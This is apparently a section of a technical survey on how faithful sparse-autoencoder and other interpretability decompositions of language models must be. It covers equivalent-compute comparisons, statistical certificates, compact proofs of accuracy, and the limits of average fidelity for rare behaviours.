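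## How faithful a decomposition must be before its explanations can be trusted

No fidelity measure has an agreed threshold for trusting an explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues call good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient for mechanistic faithfulness, which leaves open how good it has to be. Researchers have tried to determine this by comparing spliced models with weaker ones, deriving statistical guarantees, and testing whether an explanation is accurate enough to prove something about the model.

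### Comparison with a weaker model

Gao and colleagues proposed judging a spliced model by how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss. In the GPT-4 result cited earlier, the spliced model's loss matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute, although loss recovered was 98.2%.

The two figures can differ so much because a model's loss falls more and more slowly as its training compute grows. Suppose that

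loss = 1.7 + k · C^(−0.15)

where C is the compute, k is a constant, and 1.7 is the loss that no amount of compute could beat. The numbers are only illustrative. Splicing raises the loss of a weak model and a strong model by the same 0.2, and zero ablation raises both losses to 12:

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Spliced loss | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Loss recovered | 97.5% | 98% |
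| Equivalent compute | 57% | 3% |

The strong model has the higher loss recovered, but splicing has cancelled the benefit of about 97% of its training compute. A decomposition can therefore score near 100% and still cause a large loss of capability, especially in a good model.

If a model's family includes smaller models, one can compare their losses directly instead of fitting a curve. Delisle and Tan report the losses of nine models before and after splicing in one SAE, which raised the loss by 0.08 to 0.24. Pythia-6.9B's loss rose from 2.967 to 3.205, slightly worse than the 3.190 of an unaltered Pythia-1.4B. The Pythia models all trained on the same amount of text, so the smaller one used roughly a fifth of the compute. With Delisle and Tan's remedy for extreme activations, the larger model's loss was 3.180, barely better than the smaller model's. Gemma 2 9B did better, with a spliced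 loss of 2.965, still well below the 3.107 of an unaltered Gemma 2 2B.

Few papers report equivalent compute. Bushnaq and colleagues report 8 to 27% for the 67-million-parameter model, depending on how they ablate the unimportant subcomponents, and the only other published figure they know of is GPT-4's. Their decomposition covers the attention and MLP matrices of every layer, whereas the GPT-4 SAE replaces activations at one layer. They caution that the comparison assumes both models were trained about equally efficiently.

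The two groups also compare against different models. Bushnaq and colleagues use the original model at the point in its training when it had the same loss, while Gao and colleagues use a separate model trained with less compute. A model stopped partway through training is usually worse than one whose training was planned to end there, so the first method probably gives higher percentages.

Equivalent compute makes it clear that 98% is not nearly perfect, but it is hard to use as a threshold, and nobody has shown that explanations become reliable above any particular percentage. A figure of 10% does not mean that the SAE explains 10% of GPT-4. It also does not show which abilities the spliced model has lost, which may differ from those that a model trained with a tenth of the compute would lack.

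### A statistical certificate

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, try to certify that an SAE preserves enough of a model's predictions. Their method is as follows:

1. Run the SAE on 2.24 million tokens of web text, keeping the 64 largest latents on each token. Every latent that appears goes into a pool.
2. Splice the SAE, restricted to this pool, into the model and measure the loss on N new sequences of 32 tokens.
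3. Add the measured differences from the original model and an allowance for sampling error. The total is an upper limit on the original model's average loss over all text of the same kind.

The guarantee requires that no single loss be unlimited, so they average each prediction with a uniform guess over the vocabulary. For Llama 3 8B, this keeps every loss between about 1 and 18 bits. The limit is

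original loss ≤ L + G + Δm + 2Δ√(ln(3/δ)/2N) + Δ√(ln(6/δ)/2N)

Here L is the loss of the spliced model, and G is the average absolute difference between the original loss and the loss after splicing without the pool restriction. The share of inputs that need a latent outside the pool is m. Δ is the range of possible losses, about 17 bits, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, 5% in the experiments. For the SAE at layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, with 10,000 sequences, the terms are:

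| Term | Bits |
|---|---|
| Loss of the spliced model, L | 6.206 |
| Difference from the original, G | 0.915 |
| Latents missing from the pool, Δm | 0.049 |
| Sampling allowance for L and m | 0.486 |
| Sampling allowance for G | 0.263 |
| Upper limit | 7.919 |

The upper bound of 7.919 bits counts the SAE's damage twice. The spliced loss of 6.206 bits already includes the 0.92 bits by which it exceeds the original loss of 5.289, and adding G counts them again. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that they could bound the original model's loss more tightly without the SAE, at 5.499 bits. They include the SAE so that the bound becomes useless if the SAE is unfaithful. But someone who only wants to know how faithful the SAE is could bound G itself. The same statistics show with 95% confidence that G is at most about 1.15 bits at layer 30, which is easier to interpret than 7.919.

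They count a certificate as informative if the limit is below 16.97 bits, the loss from guessing uniformly over the vocabulary. The table shows the results for SAEs at different layers. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test of common sense, on which the original model scores 63% and guessing scores 25%.

| Layer | KL divergence (bits) | Same top token | HellaSwag | Limit with unlimited data (bits) | Sequences needed |
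|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.05 | 1% | 27% | 26.29 | Never certified |
| 12 | 7.70 | 15% | 31% | 19.32 | Never certified |
| 16 | 5.93 | 18% | 40% | 17.05 | Never certified |
| 20 | 3.87 | 36% | 44% | 12.52 | 450,000 |
| 24 | 2.96 | 47% | 54% | 10.72 | 150,000 |
| 28 | 3.06 | 50% | 56% | 10.55 | 90,000 |
| 30 | 1.11 | 67% | 58% | 7.17 | 10,000 |

The last column uses a stricter version of the limit, which allows for every possible pool of the same size.

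Uniform guessing is a weak standard. The SAE at layer 20 passes, although the spliced model's top token matches the original's only 36% of the time and the model loses half of its advantage over guessing on HellaSwag. A stricter test could require the limit to be below the loss of a smaller model.

The best result also comes from layer 30, the site with the least computation after it. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, numbered from 0, so only one layer follows. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal checked whether late SAEs do well only because their errors pass through fewer layers. They compared the damage a fixed number of layers after each splice, and found that the errors of late SAEs were smaller to begin with and were amplified less.

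Some of the early failures may have occurred because the test allowed too few active latents. The Llama SAE was designed for 192 per token, and the test allowed 64. At layer 30, allowing 128 cut the number of sequences needed from about 5,000 to 1,000 (tested at finer intervals than in the table). Depth also does not always matter much, since the basic limit hardly varied between layers in GPT-2 small.

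Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal state that the certificate covers predictions, not the meaning or causal role of any latent. An SAE with unreadable latents would get the same certificate if its losses were the same. The guarantee also holds only for text like the sample. In their tests, the limits stayed informative when 15% of the tokens were replaced at random, but not when the text was entirely random.

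### Proofs of accuracy

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a much harder test, in which an explanation has to help prove how accurate a model is. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, and copies the numbers it attends to.

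A proof here is a calculation on the model's weights that gives a minimum accuracy, and an argument that the true accuracy is always at least that high. The simplest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million. An explanation can reduce this computation by showing that many inputs don't need to be checked separately.

But the proof has to give the parts the explanation leaves out whatever values would reduce accuracy most, instead of setting them to zero or to their average. Gross and colleagues call this "pessimal ablation". It prevents an unfaithful explanation from yielding a high guarantee by luck.

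| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Treat the model's internal paths separately and ignore the order of the numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the way attention grows with the number | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Approximate one path, with a crude limit on the error | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

Understanding the model made the proof about 4 million times shorter and lost less than 5 percentage points. Even shorter proofs lost much more, because they relied on simplifications that were not quite true of the model.

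Gross and colleagues also compared models using proofs of the same length. Some proofs treat the matrix of attention scores as if it had rank one, meaning that it varies along only one direction. The closer a model's matrix was to rank one, the higher its guaranteed accuracy tended to be. In the clearest case, closeness to rank one accounted for 41% of the variation in guaranteed accuracy between models. Guaranteed accuracy at a given proof length could therefore measure faithfulness, although they describe the evidence as suggestive.

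The main obstacle is how errors combine. When Gross and colleagues separately approximated each of the four matrices that produce the attention scores, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee useless. In the earlier example, each layer of an 18-layer model adds a 5% error that later layers leave unchanged. A proof would have to allow for a total error of 90% instead of 21% unless it ruled out the errors lining up.

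Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why they don't. If so, a faithful explanation of a large model could fail this test. They suggest settling for estimates of typical behaviour instead of guarantees. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, shares a draft by Gabriel Wu that gives a heuristic explanation of the same kind of model.

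### Different claims need different coverage

How much of a model a decomposition must capture depends on what the researcher wants to claim. The easiest claim to support is that a mechanism contributes to a behaviour. Suppose a model's logit for refusing a request is 5 higher than its logit for answering, and suppressing a group of latents reduces this gap to 3. The group contributes to the refusal, even if nobody can explain the remaining gap. Large errors elsewhere in the decomposition do not undermine this claim, as long as the intervention changed only what the researcher meant to change.

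It takes much more to show that nothing else contributes. The researcher has to account for the remaining 3 logits. A small residual does not rule out other contributions, because a small component can have a large effect. Removing the whole residual at once is not a complete test either, because the effects of its parts can cancel out.

Claims that a model never does something are the hardest to support, and average fidelity says very little about them. Suppose that a behaviour occurs on 1 token in 1,000 and that ablation does equal damage at every token. Two SAEs could have these values of loss recovered:

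| | Ordinary tokens | Tokens with the behaviour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even SAE | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Uneven SAE | 99.1% | 0% | 99.0% |

The uneven SAE leaves the behaviour completely unexplained. A researcher who searched its latents for signs of the behaviour might find none and wrongly conclude that the model lacks it. Real SAEs are likely to fail in this way, since they tend to miss rare features.

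The statistical certificate would not reveal the problem. Even the largest possible error, 17 bits, adds only 0.017 bits to the average loss if it occurs on 1 token in 1,000, far less than the 0.75 bits of sampling allowances at layer 30.

Researchers who don't know where the behaviour occurs can't measure fidelity there, so they have to check individual tokens for failures. If n randomly chosen tokens contain no failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 tokens, and ruling out 1 in a million takes about 3 million.

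Even then, the result holds only for the kind of text sampled. However large n was, the sample would not reveal a behaviour triggered by a phrase it never contained. A decomposition may also fail most on unusual text, as it did on the scrambled request for malware.

A proof covers every input, but the accuracy it guarantees has to be close to 100% to rule out rare errors. In the experiments by Gross and colleagues, a guarantee of 95.3% accuracy still allows wrong answers on almost 800,000 of the 17 million inputs.

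### How often attribution graphs explain a prompt

The earlier count of prompts without a satisfying explanation comes from the companion study to *Circuit Tracing*, by Lindsey and colleagues (2025). They judged that their graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Shi and colleagues list no newer figure of this kind in their September 2026 survey. They note that the estimate of a quarter is the researchers' own judgement and that the researchers called it hard to quantify.

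This share is useful as a warning about published examples. Researchers tend to publish the graphs they can make sense of, so successful cases are weak evidence of the chances of success on a new prompt. Someone who has to explain a particular output, such as a harmful answer reported by a user, cannot choose an easier prompt. The share does not measure fidelity, because a satisfying explanation can still be wrong.

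A more objective count would start with randomly chosen prompts. Researchers would use each graph to predict the effects of several interventions, write down the predictions before intervening, and report the share of prompts on which they held. This would not test whether the graph was complete, but it would replace a judgment of satisfaction with a result that other people could check.

### Noise and the case against perfect fidelity

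Perfect fidelity is arguably the wrong aim, because some of what a model computes is noise. In the toy models of Gross and colleagues, for example, a small part of the attention scores depends on the positions of the numbers, which are irrelevant to finding the largest. Setting this part to zero changed average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%. Reproducing this part would make an explanation more faithful, but it wouldn't help explain how the models find the largest number.

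Gao and colleagues suggested that language models may contain noise, which would explain the apparent floor on SAE error. If they are right, an SAE that leaves out the noise is working correctly, and requiring zero error would make it waste latents on noise.

However, failing to find structure in a residual does not show that it is noise. Gross and colleagues removed the suspect part and measured the effect. One can test an SAE similarly by replacing each token's residual with one from an unrelated text and checking whether the predictions change. Braun and colleagues tested the highest-variance direction in one layer of GPT-2 small this way, and their result makes it reasonable to ignore that direction for tokens after the first.

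The residuals of current SAEs do not look like pure noise. Leaving out the residual of GPT-4's SAE raised the model's loss more than leaving out noise should have. More realistic baselines weakened Gurnee's comparison with random errors, but they did not show that SAE errors were harmless.

One could also estimate the noise by training the same model twice from different random starts and measuring how much the predictions differ. A decomposition that differed from the original model by less than this would keep most of what training reliably produces. But a fault that only one of the two models had could also fall within that margin, and someone checking that model would need to find it.

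What counts as noise also depends on the question. In the toy models, the position-dependent part is noise for average accuracy, but it could still decide the answer on particular inputs. A change of 0.01 percentage points is a net change of about 1,700 answers out of 17 million, and more may have changed if some went from right to wrong and others the reverse.
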